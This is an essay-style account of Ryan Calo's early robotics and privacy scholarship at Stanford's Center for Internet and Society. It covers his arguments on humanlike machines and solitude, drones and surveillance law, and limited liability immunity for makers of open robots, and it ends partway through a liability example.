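# Ryan Calo's early robotics and privacy work at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society

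## Calo's post at Stanford and the state of robotics law around 2008

Ryan Calo is an American law professor at the University of Washington who writes about privacy, robots and artificial intelligence. From 2008 to 2012 he worked at the Center for Internet and Society (CIS), a technology law and policy program at Stanford Law School, where he wrote some of the earliest American legal scholarship on consumer robots. In his papers from those years, he argued that humanlike machines can harm privacy without collecting any data, that drones might revive privacy law, and that makers of programmable robots need limited protection from lawsuits.

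The period matters to robotics law mainly because Calo chose to begin with practical questions of liability. Earlier legal authors had tended to ask whether a machine could commit a crime or hold rights, while Calo asked who pays when a dinner guest trips over a robotic vacuum cleaner or a teenager reprograms the household robot to menace a sister. By the time Calo left Stanford, American lawyers had a bar association committee on robots, a university program on the law of driverless cars and an annual conference, We Robot. Calo was involved in all three.

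### From a law firm to CIS

Lawrence Lessig, a legal scholar of the internet, founded CIS in 2000. *Center for Internet & Society (CIS)*, a directory entry by the industry group Silicon Valley Robotics, describes it as a public interest program that studies how law and new technology together help or harm things like free speech, privacy and scientific inquiry. CIS also represents clients through its Fair Use Project and Cyberlaw Clinic.

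Calo came to CIS as a privacy lawyer. The curriculum vitae in the University of Washington's *Ryan Calo* lists a year as clerk to a federal appeals judge, then two years, 2006 to 2008, at the law firm Covington & Burling in Washington. Calo advised companies there on data security, privacy and telecommunications, according to Robohub's *The law with Ryan Calo* (2010), the notes to a podcast interview. None of this involved robots, and neither did Calo's first posts on the CIS blog. Stanford CIS's *Ryan Calo* lists several from autumn 2008, including one on a consumer genetics panel and one on the sea charts of thirteenth-century sailors, which Calo compared to wikis. Calo had to learn the engineering later and was relaxed about the limits of that knowledge. A $300 handbook of robotics on the shelf was "mostly for show," Calo told New Times, a newspaper in San Luis Obispo, California, in May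 2012.

Calo's job title changed several times, and the dates are approximate because CIS used the titles loosely. Calo was a residential fellow in October 2009. Stanford CIS's *BRIGHT IDEAS*, an interview from about mid-2010, uses both "residential fellow" and "Senior Research Fellow" on the same page. By September 2010 Calo was running the center's Consumer Privacy Project, and in January 2011 the New York Times called Calo its director, in a passage that *The Problems Of Web Surveillance* (2011) reproduces. Notices on the Stanford CIS site from early 2011 list Calo as a "lecturer." The last title, Director of Privacy and Robotics, appears in Stanford CIS press notices by late 2011.

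Calo still held that post in May 2012. KCRW's guest page, *Ryan Calo*, lists it alongside "incoming Professor of Law at the University of Washington," and Calo moved to Seattle later that year. Robotics was therefore part of the job title only near the end of the four years at Stanford. For most of that time, Calo wrote about robots from a post in consumer privacy, which may be one reason the privacy arguments came first.

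### What counted as a robot, and why start from the internet

Calo took his definition of a robot from P. W. Singer's book on military robots, *Wired for War*. In a footnote to *Open Robotics*, Calo (2011) describes a robot as a combination of sensors, processors and effectors that together let it function as an artificial organism. Sensors take in information about the surroundings, and processors use it to select an action. Effectors, which engineers also call actuators, act on the physical world. They include wheels, grippers and a vacuum cleaner's brushes.

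A desktop computer with a webcam meets the first two parts of the definition, sensing and computing, but not the third, acting. Calo thought most of the legal difference lay in that third part, because a robot that crashes can injure someone, while a computer that crashes loses a document. But the definition alone is broad enough to include a car's antilock brakes, which sense, compute and act. Calo therefore narrowed the subject to what *Open Robotics* calls personal robots, meaning robots for personal, service or business use rather than factory or military use. He also limited it to standalone robots, which excludes controllers embedded in other products. Driverless cars, which took up a good share of the center's robotics work, meet the three-part test but fit awkwardly in a category for which Calo's usual example was the Roomba, a robotic vacuum cleaner.

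Calo approached these machines through cyberlaw, the legal scholarship that grew up around the internet from the mid-1990s. Robohub's *A horse of a different color* (2014) gives Calo's later account of how the field arose. Buyers could suddenly reach sellers' websites anywhere, so courts had to revisit basic questions about which of them had jurisdiction. People could copy and edit software and other digital goods, which raised new questions about ownership.

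Lawyers disagreed early on about whether internet law deserved to be a field at all. In 1996 the federal judge Frank Easterbrook said that it did not. He argued that although plenty of cases involve horses, a law school course on "The Law of the Horse" would be shallow and would miss the principles that unify the cases. Lessig replied in 1999 that studying how law operates in cyberspace teaches something about regulation everywhere. In the book *Code*, he added that software and hardware constrain what people can do, much as laws do.

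By the time Calo reached Stanford, the debate had moved on to innovation. People disagreed about whether customers could plug their own equipment into a telephone or cable network, and whether an internet provider could slow down some traffic and favor the rest. Jonathan Zittrain, another internet scholar, worried about devices such as the iPhone that run only what the vendor allows. Others fought over the scope of Section 230, the 1996 law under which websites are not treated as the publisher of what their users post. Calo concluded from all these disputes that the more open a platform, network or device is to outside contributors, the more innovation it supports.

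A scholar at CIS could hardly have avoided that lesson. Lessig had founded the center, and its faculty director, Barbara van Schewick, had written a book modeling how the internet's design affects innovation by startups and other firms. Personal robots were going to run operating systems, load software and connect to the internet, so the lesson seemed to apply to them too. But Calo's own footnotes show that it is less settled than the summary suggests. He cites a 2001 article which found that the danger fixed-function internet appliances pose to innovation depends on the class of appliance, and he notes Zittrain's view that enough security breaches could lead people to prefer locked-down machines. Both points matter more for robots that can physically act on their surroundings.

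### Robot law before Calo

Lawyers had been thinking about computers and injury for decades. Calo found a 1963 article in which Harvey Levin predicted that accidents involving computers would "fit within the recognized principles of tort law," the law of civil wrongs. Writing about intelligent machines was more speculative. Lehman-Wilzig (1981), in *Frankenstein unbound. Towards a legal definition of artificial intelligence*, concentrated on "humanoid" criminality. The article sorted harmful behavior by AI into four categories, using examples from cybernetics research and science fiction, and then considered which existing legal categories a future law of such machines could build on.

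Eleven years later, Lawrence Solum (1992) asked in *Legal personhood for artificial intelligences* whether an AI could become a legal person. He tested the idea on an AI that serves as a trustee and on one that claims constitutional rights. He acknowledged that the question was "only theoretical," because no program of the day had capacities that would justify a court in taking the question seriously.

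Calo called both articles excellent but set their main question aside. The view that robot law before 2008 was mostly about responsibility and rights is largely Calo's own, and it slightly oversimplifies Lehman-Wilzig. In a 2009 blog post, Calo credited Lehman-Wilzig's 1981 article with anticipating some of the problems robots would cause for ordinary tort concepts such as foreseeability and product misuse. Calo shifted the discussion to consumer machines, from the Roomba to the small humanoid Nao. In the 2010 interview with the law professor Danielle Citron, he described two lines of research on these machines. One was about how robots affect society, especially privacy, and whether existing law can cope. The other was about which legal rules would keep robots safe and their makers accountable without stifling innovation.

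When asked which areas of law robots would affect most over the next ten years, Calo named product liability, privacy and labor law. The labor point came from a colleague, F. Daniel Siciliano. He had speculated that if a fast food chain replaced even one job with a robot, the shift from payroll to capital spending could upset a state program that depends on payroll tax. Calo did not develop this point in the Stanford papers on robots.

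Calo's case for urgency rested on the market for robots. *Open Robotics* cites a 2007 United Nations count of 4.1 million robots working in people's homes, and iRobot, which makes the Roomba, said by 2011 that it had sold more than five million robots. In the laboratory, researchers had programmed the PR2, a robot from the Silicon Valley startup Willow Garage, to fold laundry and fetch things from a refrigerator. Calo also repeated Honda's prediction that by 2020 it would sell as many robots as cars, which it did not come close to doing. The actual sales figures were solid, but they were for vacuum cleaners and other simple machines. The versatile household robot, for which Calo most wanted new law, was still a research platform.

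### The panel, the committee and the cars

On 12 November 2009 Calo and Siciliano put on a panel at the law school about the present, near future and far future of robots and the law. The announcement, *Legal Challenges In An Age Of Robotics* (Calo, 2009), lists Siciliano, the technology forecaster Paul Saffo and Kenneth Anderson, a law professor who worked on the laws of war, with Calo as moderator. Saffo said that about two-thirds of Roomba owners had named their machine. Anderson described soldiers who risked their lives to keep bomb-disposal robots from getting shot. In a later post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, Anderson recalled being struck by how many battlefield questions had counterparts in areas such as elder care.

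Calo also took up a point from Anderson, who had noted on the panel that military contractors are largely immune when the weapons they build cause accidents. Calo saw this as evidence that robots had flourished where some form of immunity already existed. Gorlick (2009), in *As robots become more common, Stanford experts consider the legal challenges*, quoted Calo as saying that the law would need to immunize manufacturers "in appropriate circumstances." Some readers of the press coverage thought Calo was calling for total immunity. Calo replied in a blog post, *Robotics & The Law*, that manufacturers should be immune only from certain kinds of claims, and expressed uncertainty about having the details right.

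Gorlick, writing for Stanford's news service, described Calo and colleagues as "among the first in the country" to study the law of personal robots. A university has reasons to promote its own researchers, but a list that Calo published the next month makes the claim believable. *Audio/Video Of Robotics And The Law Panel* (Calo, 2009) gives fifteen links to "just a few of the people" thinking about robots and either law or ethics, and few of the links belong to legal scholars. The fifteen include university or blog pages for two of the three panelists, Saffo's site, a congressional caucus and a roboticist at Georgia Tech.

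By mid-2010 Calo was about to become co-chair of the committee on robotics and artificial intelligence in the American Bar Association's science and technology section. Calo held that position when *Open Robotics* came out in 2011, and a biography at the Federalist Society, a lawyers' organization, shows Calo still co-chairing the committee after the move to Seattle.

*National Robotics Week* (Calo, 2010) announced the first such week, scheduled for 10 to 18 April 2010, as an effort by companies, universities and museums to raise awareness of American robotics. Calo was a member of its programming group and helped organize a "Robot Block Party" at Stanford, where roboticists showed their machines to the public. CIS hosted the party again in 2011, and in 2012 it added a job fair. By then, New Times reported, the week included more than 150 events across all fifty states. This work promoted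 robotics and put Calo in regular contact with the industry whose liability the papers discuss.

CIS's most practical robotics project was on driverless cars. When John Markoff of the New York Times learned that Google was testing one on public roads, he asked Calo and CIS whether that was legal. CIS followed Nevada's rulemaking for autonomous vehicles through 2011, and in January 2012 it opened a project called Legal Aspects of Autonomous Driving. Calo founded the project and Bryant Walker Smith ran it. Smith was a lawyer and former transportation engineer with a joint fellowship at CIS and Stanford's automotive research center.

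In 2012, Smith taught what Stanford CIS's *Bryant Walker Smith* calls the first legal course on automated driving. The main publication, "Automated Vehicles Are Probably Legal in the United States," came out that November, after Calo had left, and is a book-length analysis with more than 650 footnotes. The same month, Smith moderated a CIS panel on how an autonomous driving bill becomes law, and Hauert (2012) lists the head of Nevada's motor vehicle department and Google's legal director among the speakers. Smith later moved to the University of South Carolina and continued the work there. He coauthored the widely used levels of driving automation, drafted a model state law, and remains an affiliate scholar of CIS.

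### Engineers and communication scholars

Before writing on liability, Calo talked to people who build robots, including Andrew Ng and Oussama Khatib at Stanford and several engineers at Willow Garage. Ng had helped design STAIR, a metal frame with cameras and a single gripping arm, mounted on the lower half of a Segway scooter. Depending on its program, STAIR could call an elevator, fetch a stapler from another room or unload a dishwasher. It was a good example of the kind of machine that worried Calo, because nobody could predict what its owner would have it do.

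The engineers told Calo that safety was their first priority, and described sensors, motors and materials that make injuries less likely. Calo believed them but concluded that a foolproof personal robot was unlikely. He expected that someone would get hurt, through imperfect design or through the carelessness or malice of whoever controlled the robot. If the robot ran open-source software, which might have hundreds of contributors, it would be hard to say who was at fault. These conversations gave his liability work technical grounding that the older literature lacked, but they also gave it the perspective of people who build robots. Willow Garage had committed itself to open robots and stood to gain from the protection Calo went on to propose. He had no injured consumer's account to weigh against the engineers', because no court had yet heard a test case about a general-purpose robot that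 hurt someone.

Another group of Stanford academics, in the communication department, had influenced Calo earlier. In a CIS blog post on 2 January 2009, *Devices As Themselves Social*, he wrote that conversations with them, and the research they recommended, pointed to a change in how people deal with computers. Voices, avatars and natural language were making machines less like passive tools and more like someone to talk to. One example was SGT Star, the US Army's virtual recruiter, which answered questions aloud, showed different moods and made jokes. Its developer said it had handled more than two million questions since 2006.

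The post names none of the scholars. The department's best-known researcher on the subject was Clifford Nass, whose experiments had found that people apply social rules such as politeness to computers they know to be machines. Calo saw a privacy problem in that finding, and his article about it, *People Can Be So Fake*, was circulating by September 2009, two months before the robotics panel.

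## How robots affect privacy, from humanlike design to drones

Calo soon included the argument about humanlike machines in a broader account of robots and privacy. His chapter *Robots and Privacy* divided the effects into direct surveillance, increased access to private places, and social meaning. Lin (2011) announced the anthology containing the chapter in December 2011, in *Robot ethics book released by MIT Press*. Calo's two-page article *Peeping Hals* (2011) gave the same list, which engineers later used in *Privacy-Sensitive Robotics* (2018).

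Direct surveillance is the most familiar of these effects. In a summary of the chapter on the Lifeboat Foundation's website, Calo mentioned remote-controlled insects and robots that soften their bodies to squeeze through small openings. Both let people see into places they could not enter. The worry is older than such robots. In *Peeping HALs*, a longer essay from 2010, Calo retold how the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum asked in 1976 why the Defense Department was paying for speech recognition research. The official answer was that the Navy wanted to control ships by voice. Weizenbaum suspected wiretapping, because every tapped call needed a human listener and machines could replace most listeners. Calo thought Weizenbaum had missed many harmless uses, such as voice-controlled wheelchairs, but was right about surveillance.

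The second effect is access. A robot with a camera, a microphone and an internet connection gives outsiders a way into the home. Calo cited a study showing that attackers could remotely hack several robots then on sale and reach their video and audio. Home robots such as the Rovio and the Spykee were more or less webcams on wheels. Governments could obtain the same feeds through the right legal process. The concern about hacking proved justified in 2024, when strangers took control of Ecovacs robot vacuums in several American cities and shouted racial slurs through the speakers.

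Calo thought both problems had fairly ordinary remedies. Police departments could adopt strict policies on robots, and consumer protection law could require adequate security. Harms from a robot's social meaning were harder to remedy, because they could occur even if the robot was secure and nobody used it to spy.

### Harm without any data

*People Can Be So Fake* opens its argument by criticizing privacy scholars for assuming that a technology matters to privacy only when it makes it easier to collect, process or disseminate information. Scholars disagreed about which of these activities was worst. Michael Froomkin concentrated on collection, while Tal Zarsky held that watching and listening meant little until someone recorded and used the results. The judge Richard Posner went further and argued that a computer sifting through private data cannot invade privacy, because it is not sentient.

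Calo thought this approach left out the person in front of the machine. Posner may be right that the computer has no experience of watching anyone, but that person can still feel watched. In the November 2009 draft of *People Can Be So Fake*, Calo credited Ruth Gavison and Julie Cohen with the earlier insight that observation can reduce people's privacy even if nobody gathers information. Scholars had treated this as a side effect of surveillance, but Calo applied it to design, including the design of machines that don't watch anyone.

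The next step in the argument relies on Clifford Nass's finding that people treat computers socially. Nass and Byron Reeves found this by repeating known experiments on how people treat each other, with a computer in place of one of the people. They explained that human brains evolved in a world where anything that behaved like a person was a person. Voices, faces and eyes set off social reactions, including a feeling of being observed and evaluated.

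Calo connected this to older ideas about the purpose of privacy. Alan Westin had written that people need moments "off stage," when they can be angry, lustful or dreamy without an audience. Cohen had argued that pervasive monitoring pushes people's choices toward the bland and the mainstream. Calo reasoned that if a humanlike machine makes people feel they have an audience, it should cause some of the same losses. People would have less solitude with such machines in their bedrooms and cars, and they may become less curious if they have to go through one to get information.

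Calo's main example was Ms. Dewey, the host of a search engine that Microsoft ran as a marketing campaign. She was a video image of an actress who stood behind the search box and reacted to what users typed. If a user waited too long, she tapped impatiently on the screen. A conventional privacy analysis would ask whether Microsoft logged the queries, how long it kept them, and who else could see them. Even if Microsoft had logged nothing, someone looking up an embarrassing symptom or a fringe political group would have had to do it in front of Ms. Dewey, and might have searched for something else.

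Calo said that encryption and anonymization could not help here, because they control who learns what about whom, and in this version of the case nobody learns anything. Legal protections do little better. People buy robots and talking phones voluntarily, so a company can usually answer a complaint by pointing to the customer's consent. But a customer cannot really consent to an effect that is mostly unconscious. Calo suggested that sellers might have to warn buyers about the effect, as they would about other hidden dangers.

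The thesis *Rethinking Privacy in the Age of Social Robots* similarly argues that writing on robot ethics recognizes only informational harms, and so misses people's need to withdraw from company now and then. I would accept most of this conceptual argument, but whether machines actually disturb solitude in this way is an empirical question.

### The experiments and their replications

A reviewer at Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, praised Calo for bringing dozens of technical studies into the field. That work was useful, but it also makes his argument depend on psychology findings, some of which later researchers have failed to reproduce.

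The most relevant experiment is *When the Interface Is a Face*, by Lee Sproull and colleagues (1996). They told students that the study was a test of a career guidance program. Half the students answered questions from a text display and half from a talking face. The researchers explained that the face was simulated and that no human would see the answers. Even so, the students who saw the face were more aroused, took longer to respond, presented themselves more favorably, revealed less and skipped some questions. This is close to the effect Calo needed, although it comes from one short session with an unfamiliar program.

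Bateson, Nettle and Roberts (2006) ran a different sort of test in *Cues of Being Watched Enhance Cooperation in a Real-World Setting*. For ten weeks they put a picture above the honesty box in a university coffee room, alternating weekly between a pair of eyes and flowers. People paid nearly three times as much in the weeks with eyes. Calo wrote that the eyes led people to pay "far more often," but the researchers did not track individual payments. They compared the money in the box with the amount of milk used, so the result rests on ten weekly totals from one room.

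Rickenberg and Reeves had people do tasks on websites with no animated character, with one that appeared to be reading a book, or with one that followed what they were doing. People were most anxious with the attentive character and completed fewer tasks. Catherine Zanbaka and colleagues set people mathematics problems and found that a virtual onlooker affected performance about as much as a real one. Burnham and Hare had 96 volunteers play a game in which they could donate money, and a photograph of the robot Kismet on the screen raised donations by 30 percent.

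Northover, Pedersen and colleagues (2017) later combined the existing experiments on eyes and generosity in two meta-analyses, *Artificial Surveillance Cues Do Not Increase Generosity*, and found that images of eyes did not make people more generous. Dear, Dutton and Fox (2019) found that such images reduced antisocial behavior, such as littering and theft, by about a third. The effect may therefore be real but limited to discouraging bad conduct. That would give little support to Calo's argument, which is about people giving up harmless things they would have done alone.

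Calo considered the objection that people would get used to social machines, as the rich get used to servants, and answered that the effects did not seem to wear off. In *Eye Images Increase Generosity, but Not for Long*, however, Sparks and Barclay (2013) found that a brief exposure to images of eyes made people more generous but a longer one did not. Heyselaar (2023) repeated one of Nass's best-known experiments, in which people rated a computer more politely when the same computer asked for the rating. In *The CASA Theory No Longer Applies to Desktop Computers*, Heyselaar reported that this politeness had disappeared and suggested that people may treat machines socially only while the technology is new.

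None of this evidence comes from a robot kept in someone's home for a year. Because robots move around and can be touched, people may keep responding to them socially for longer than they would to a desktop computer. Calo was careful about this when discussing Herb, a robotic butler that Intel was developing, which had an arm and no recognizable face. Calo called it an empirical question whether Herb would feel like a pet, a family member or a permanent house guest. But the general claim that people are "hardwired" to react this way, however familiar they are with the technology, now looks too strong.

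### When people tell machines more

Another problem for the argument is that people often confide in machines. In *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Lucas, Gratch and colleagues had 239 people talk about their health with a virtual interviewer on a screen. They told some participants that a computer controlled the interviewer and others that a person did. Those who believed they were talking to a computer were less afraid of disclosing things, did less to manage the impression they made and showed more sadness.

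This does not contradict Sproull and colleagues, who compared a face with text, because Lucas and colleagues kept the face and changed what people believed about who or what controlled it. A face may make people more guarded than a text box does, while the absence of a human listener makes them more open. If so, the net effect depends on what the machine replaces. Replacing a silent search engine with a talking one could inhibit people, while replacing a nurse with a virtual interviewer could make them more open.

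Chatbots have made the second case very common. In *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, a survey of 1,060 American teenagers, Common Sense Media (2025) found that about a third of those who used AI companions had discussed something important or serious with the companion instead of a person. In a four-week trial with nearly a thousand adults, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that people who typed to ChatGPT showed more emotion per message than people who spoke to it. This fits the idea that a voice makes people hold back somewhat, but it hardly suggests that people who use talking machines are too inhibited to say anything personal.

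Calo had evidence for this at the time. *Peeping HALs* describes ELLEgirlBuddy, a marketing program that posed as a sixteen-year-old girl with body image problems and recorded millions of instant messages with teenagers. It also returns to the Army's SGT Star. A potential recruit might ask the program about the policy on gay soldiers but might not ask a human recruiter, and the Army kept the transcript. Calo classed these programs as information gatherers and put machines that disturb solitude in another category. But both kinds use the same humanlike traits, and the two articles never quite explain when those traits will make people say less and when more.

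In the Lifeboat summary, Calo warned that records of people's dealings with social machines might "make a psychotherapist jealous." That warning has held up better than the prediction about curiosity. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs for a copyright lawsuit, including logs users had deleted. The order raised the old questions of who stores information and who can demand it, and encryption and deletion are relevant to both.

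### Two kinds of harm, and a use for the feeling of being watched

Calo (2010) next proposed two general categories of privacy harm in *The Boundaries of Privacy Harm*, which the *Indiana Law Journal* published in 2011. Subjective harm is the perception of unwanted observation, with the anxiety, embarrassment or fear that follows, as when a tenant learns that the landlord has been eavesdropping. Objective harm is the unanticipated or coerced use of information about a person against that person, as in identity theft. Calo compared the two to assault and battery in tort law, where assault is the apprehension of being struck and battery is the blow.

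On this account, harm can occur without a privacy violation. A person who wrongly believes there is a camera in the bedroom suffers subjective harm, even though no one inflicted it. A violation can also occur without harm of either kind, as when a hidden camera films someone who never finds out and nobody uses the footage. Many people will feel that the person filmed has been harmed anyway, and I think this is the theory's least attractive consequence.

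Ms. Dewey fits the subjective category only roughly. The definition refers to a belief that one is being watched, and her users knew she was a recording. Calo needs "perception" to include a gut reaction that the person would reject on reflection. That may be reasonable, but it makes the harm harder to prove and easier for a court to dismiss. Courts have also become less receptive to claims of this kind. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court held that lawyers and journalists could not sue over a surveillance law merely because they feared interception and had spent money to avoid it.

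Calo suggested in 2010 that websites could also make use of the same gut reaction, by showing a humanlike character where they collect information so that visitors would feel watched when they were. Most people feel alone when they browse the web, even though companies record what they do. Written privacy policies do not correct this feeling, because few people read them and many assume that having a "privacy policy" means a company protects their data.

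Calo (2012), in *Against Notice Skepticism in Privacy (and Elsewhere)*, developed this into a theory of "visceral" notice, which works through the experience of a product instead of through words or symbols. One version relies on familiarity. For example, a law could require phone cameras to make a shutter sound so that people nearby know someone is taking a picture. Another uses common psychological reactions to design. A formal-looking website, for example, makes people more guarded about what they disclose. The last version shows customers what a company has done with their data instead of describing its practices. Stanford CIS's *Against Notice Skepticism in Privacy and Elsewhere* (2011) compares the approach to putting engine noise back into silent electric cars.

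Calo argued that regulators should investigate these methods before giving up on notice and restricting what companies may do with data, but did not recommend any particular solution for online privacy. One of Calo's reasons was that people may not learn to ignore a repeated experience as they do a repeated message. This is probably true of the shutter sound, which gives specific information at the moment it matters. A watching face looks less promising. Sparks and Barclay's findings suggest that people stop responding to it, and Rickenberg and Reeves found that visitors trusted a website most when the animated character was monitoring them. Calo saw this added trust as a bonus, but a warning that makes people trust the website it warns them about could easily lead them to disclose more.

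### Drones as a privacy catalyst

Visceral reactions are also central to Calo's argument about drones. In *The Drone as Privacy Catalyst*, a short essay from December 2011, Calo (2011) asked why American privacy law had stalled while information technology advanced rapidly. Part of his answer was that modern privacy violations are hard to picture, such as a server matching two pieces of data or an advertiser merging its email list with another's. Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis had a much clearer image to use in *The Right to Privacy*, the 1890 article that started American privacy law. New cameras could photograph people who weren't posing, so readers could imagine a journalist in the bushes at a society wedding and the bridal party's faces in the newspaper the next morning.

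Calo thought drones could supply such an image again. At the time, federal aviation rules kept most of them on the ground, but privacy law would not have done so. In *California v. Ciraolo* (1986), the Supreme Court found no search when police flew a private plane over a suspect's backyard. In *Florida v. Riley* (1989), it allowed evidence that an officer in a helicopter had seen through missing roof panels in a greenhouse. *Kyllo v. United States* (2001) restricted police use of thermal imaging on a home, partly because the technology was not in general public use. *The Drone as Privacy Catalyst* points out that, under existing doctrine, the objection to drones would weaken as they became more common.

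Calo predicted in the essay that people would see drones over their cities, feel observed whether or not anyone used the footage, and demand change. The backlash could then force courts and lawmakers to reconsider both the flights and the legal doctrines that permitted them. He acknowledged that the government might avoid this by introducing drones gradually at large security events, or by using only drones that people on the ground could not detect. But he thought it more likely that the rules would relax and drones would "quickly fill the sky."

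Florida restricted police drones in 2013, and at least eighteen states came to require a warrant for some or all police surveillance by drone. But *Robot-Sized Gaps in Surveillance Law* (Calo, 2015) argued that lawmakers and courts had failed to think about robots more broadly, and that the new laws created gaps or left them open. A statute that covers only unmanned aircraft doesn't restrict a robot that carries the same camera along the sidewalk. The vivid image of the drone had led only to laws about drones, which is much less than Warren and Brandeis achieved.

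The larger doctrinal changes came from technologies that people cannot see working. Calo had noted in the essay that the law could shift if the Supreme Court accepted the "mosaic" theory, under which enough public observations of one person add up to a search. Six weeks later, in *United States v. Jones*, the Court ruled against police who had attached a GPS tracker to a car. The majority relied on the physical trespass, but five justices expressed concern about long-term tracking itself. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court generally required a warrant for extended records of a phone's location. The largest surveillance controversy of the decade followed the 2013 leaks about the National Security Agency, whose network surveillance Calo had used as an example of something too invisible to cause an outcry. He mentioned the revelations alongside the drone argument in a later post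 on the Stanford CIS site. The leaked documents may have given people something to picture, but if that is enough, almost any good news story could have the same effect, and drones have no special role.

In 2021 a federal appeals court relied on *Carpenter* to rule against Baltimore's aerial photography program, which covered most of the city and showed individual people only as dots. In 2024 Alaska's supreme court held that the state constitution required troopers to get a warrant before using a zoom lens to photograph the area around a home from a plane. That year Michigan's supreme court decided a case about a township that used a drone to inspect a couple's property, but it did not say whether the flight was an unconstitutional search. The US Supreme Court has not overruled *Ciraolo* or *Riley*.

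Drones did alarm the public in late 2024, when thousands of people in New Jersey reported mysterious lights overhead, many of which turned out to be ordinary aircraft. Officials imposed temporary flight bans and called for more power to detect drones and bring them down. The alarm was about security and had little to do with privacy doctrine. In 2025 the federal government moved to increase drone flights. The aviation regulator sped up approvals for police departments that send drones to emergency calls, and a June executive order promoted routine flights beyond the operator's sight.

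This looks more like the gradual introduction that Calo had considered less likely. *Privacy Nicks* (2024), a law review article about how the law normalizes surveillance, describes a wider pattern in which more sensors record more people for longer, even though privacy law is formally stronger than ever, with Europe's data protection regulation, competition among American states and a more attentive Supreme Court. Calo was right that the law could change a great deal after 2011, but drones were a small part of the reason, and police departments kept buying them.

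## Who pays when a programmable robot causes harm

In *Open Robotics*, a 2011 article in the *Maryland Law Review*, Calo predicted that the threat of lawsuits over injuries and property damage would push American companies toward robots that do only one job. Calo proposed that Congress protect the makers of more adaptable robots from some of those suits.

### Open and closed robots

Calo defines a closed robot as one that has a set function, runs only its maker's software and that the buyer is not meant to alter. The Roomba is an example. An open robot has no set function, accepts software from outsiders and has parts that the owner can replace or add to. Calo's model was the e-puck, a small Swiss robot for teaching and research that runs open-source software and works just as well after someone attaches new hardware.

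An open robot can run proprietary software as well as open-source software. Outside companies could sell programs for it, or patent a better gripper, without the robot maker's permission. Calo was wary of arrangements like Apple's App Store, where the platform's owner approves each program and can reject those that compete with its own.

The case for openness comes from Jonathan Zittrain's history of the personal computer. Early business computers came with custom software for one service. Personal computers were less powerful but could run anyone's programs, and people bought them partly for uses nobody had thought of yet. Each popular new use sold more computers, which gave programmers more reason to write for them. Calo expected robots to follow the same path if outsiders could program them. Replaceable parts would also help, because buyers who could add a better gripper later would have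 less reason to wait.

Calo acknowledged that openness alone is not enough. Outside developers need common standards, such as the USB port, and those standards can keep out better designs for a while. Robot kits, in which owners can replace almost every part, tend to do little.

### Why robot makers might not get the software industry's protection

When a program crashes and destroys someone's work, the victim usually has no useful legal claim. Under the economic loss rule, a buyer who loses only money because a product failed generally cannot sue in tort and must rely on the contract. Software contracts typically disclaim any warranty that the program suits a particular purpose, and courts have enforced those disclaimers. In 1994 a federal appeals court applied the economic loss rule to reject a company's claim against IBM over data lost when a disk drive failed.

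The rule does not protect a maker whose product injures someone or damages other property. Calo cited suits over a vehicle's fuel system, faulty navigation charts that led to a fatal plane crash, and the Therac-25, a radiation machine whose software errors harmed patients. Each product had a single purpose, and the people harmed had not reprogrammed it.

An open robot can cause the same kinds of physical harm as a closed one, but its maker has weaker defenses. Some Roomba owners dressed one as a frog and drove it across a street to imitate the video game Frogger. If that Roomba had caused an accident, iRobot could have blamed the owners for misusing or altering it. The maker of an open robot would struggle to make either argument, because the robot has no set use and the maker invited customers to alter it.

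Courts usually ask only whether the general type of accident was foreseeable, so a maker may not escape liability just because it couldn't predict what strangers would program its robot to do. Proximate cause is also difficult to establish, because the fault could lie in the hardware, the operating system, an application or some interaction among them.

Calo feared that one or two prominent cases could drive nearly every serious company to closed designs. The first plaintiffs might well be elderly or disabled people who had bought robots for help at home, and juries would sympathize with them against a company with money.

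This probably overstates how often makers would lose. An injured person still has to show that the robot was defective, and Calo's footnotes cite an Oklahoma decision that protects a manufacturer when someone else's alteration is the superseding cause of the injury. Calo drew on the example of the gun industry, arguing that lawsuits hurt gun companies whether or not the suits succeeded, because the companies had to pay to defend them. The proposal is therefore mostly about stopping suits early.

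### From the 2009 drafts to selective immunity

Calo's first version, in the November 2009 post *Robotics & The Law*, was broader and would have barred claims based on the range of things a robot could do. The post took a second idea from Section 230, which protects websites when they remove users' material as well as when they leave it up. By analogy, Calo suggested immunity for harm caused by a robot's safety features. Calo reasoned that it may be fair to hold today's carmakers liable for airbags that injure people needlessly, but that a young robot industry might not survive the same liability.

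In *Section 230 Immunity for Personal Robotics*, a working paper from the same month, Calo (2009) tentatively proposed limiting the maker's legal risk when the owner had "programmed, instructed, or 'taught'" the robot to do what it did, or when a valid safety mechanism caused the harm. His example of an actual injury was a mail delivery robot that allegedly pinned a woman to a wall and broke her toe. She settled with her employer in 1999. That robot seems to have had only one job, so the 2011 proposal would probably not have covered it.

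By 2011 Calo had limited the idea to open robots and dropped the immunity for safety features. That was a sensible cut, since a maker has more control over its own safety mechanism than over almost anything else that happens to the robot. Under *Open Robotics*, nobody could sue the maker of an open robot over an injury that resulted from:

- the use the owner chose, "no matter how tame or mundane";
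- the third-party software the owner decided to run;
- the owner's decision to add or change hardware.

The immunity would cover both lawful and unlawful uses. People could still sue if the robot was running the maker's software on unmodified hardware, or if they could show that negligent platform design caused the damage. Calo did not extend the protection to software developers, who can usually anticipate the risks of a program they write for a particular job. Congress could let the immunity expire once the industry had safety standards.

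Calo relied on two existing laws. Congress passed Section 230 after a New York court held that the online service Prodigy could be liable as the publisher of its users' messages. Calo credited the law with letting social networks and video sites grow. The 2005 firearms act protects gun makers from suits over what other people do with guns. In the 2009 post, Calo had used guns as a warning, because a maker could face liability if its gun was too easy to modify, but two years later he used the firearms act as a model.

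Neither law fits very well. Section 230 deals with publishing, where the typical injury is to someone's reputation. The firearms act is aimed at criminal or unlawful misuse of a gun that worked as designed, while the immunity Calo proposed would also cover harm from lawful uses, such as mowing the lawn.

Calo rejected blanket immunity, citing the General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 as an example. According to Calo, the act shielded makers of small planes from lawsuits for eighteen years and rescued a nearly bankrupt industry, but a similar law for robots would remove an incentive to make them safe. Calo misdescribed the act, which is a narrower precedent because it bars suits over aircraft more than eighteen years old and leaves makers liable for newer ones. However, *The Need to Be Open*, Calo's article for the news site Mashable from about 2013, listed general aviation among the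 models for a "narrow immunity."

### The neighbor's fence

In Calo's example of how the immunity would work, an owner runs third-party yard-work software and the robot breaks a neighbor's fence. Neither the owner nor the neighbor could sue the robot's maker. The result is less clear if the facts change.

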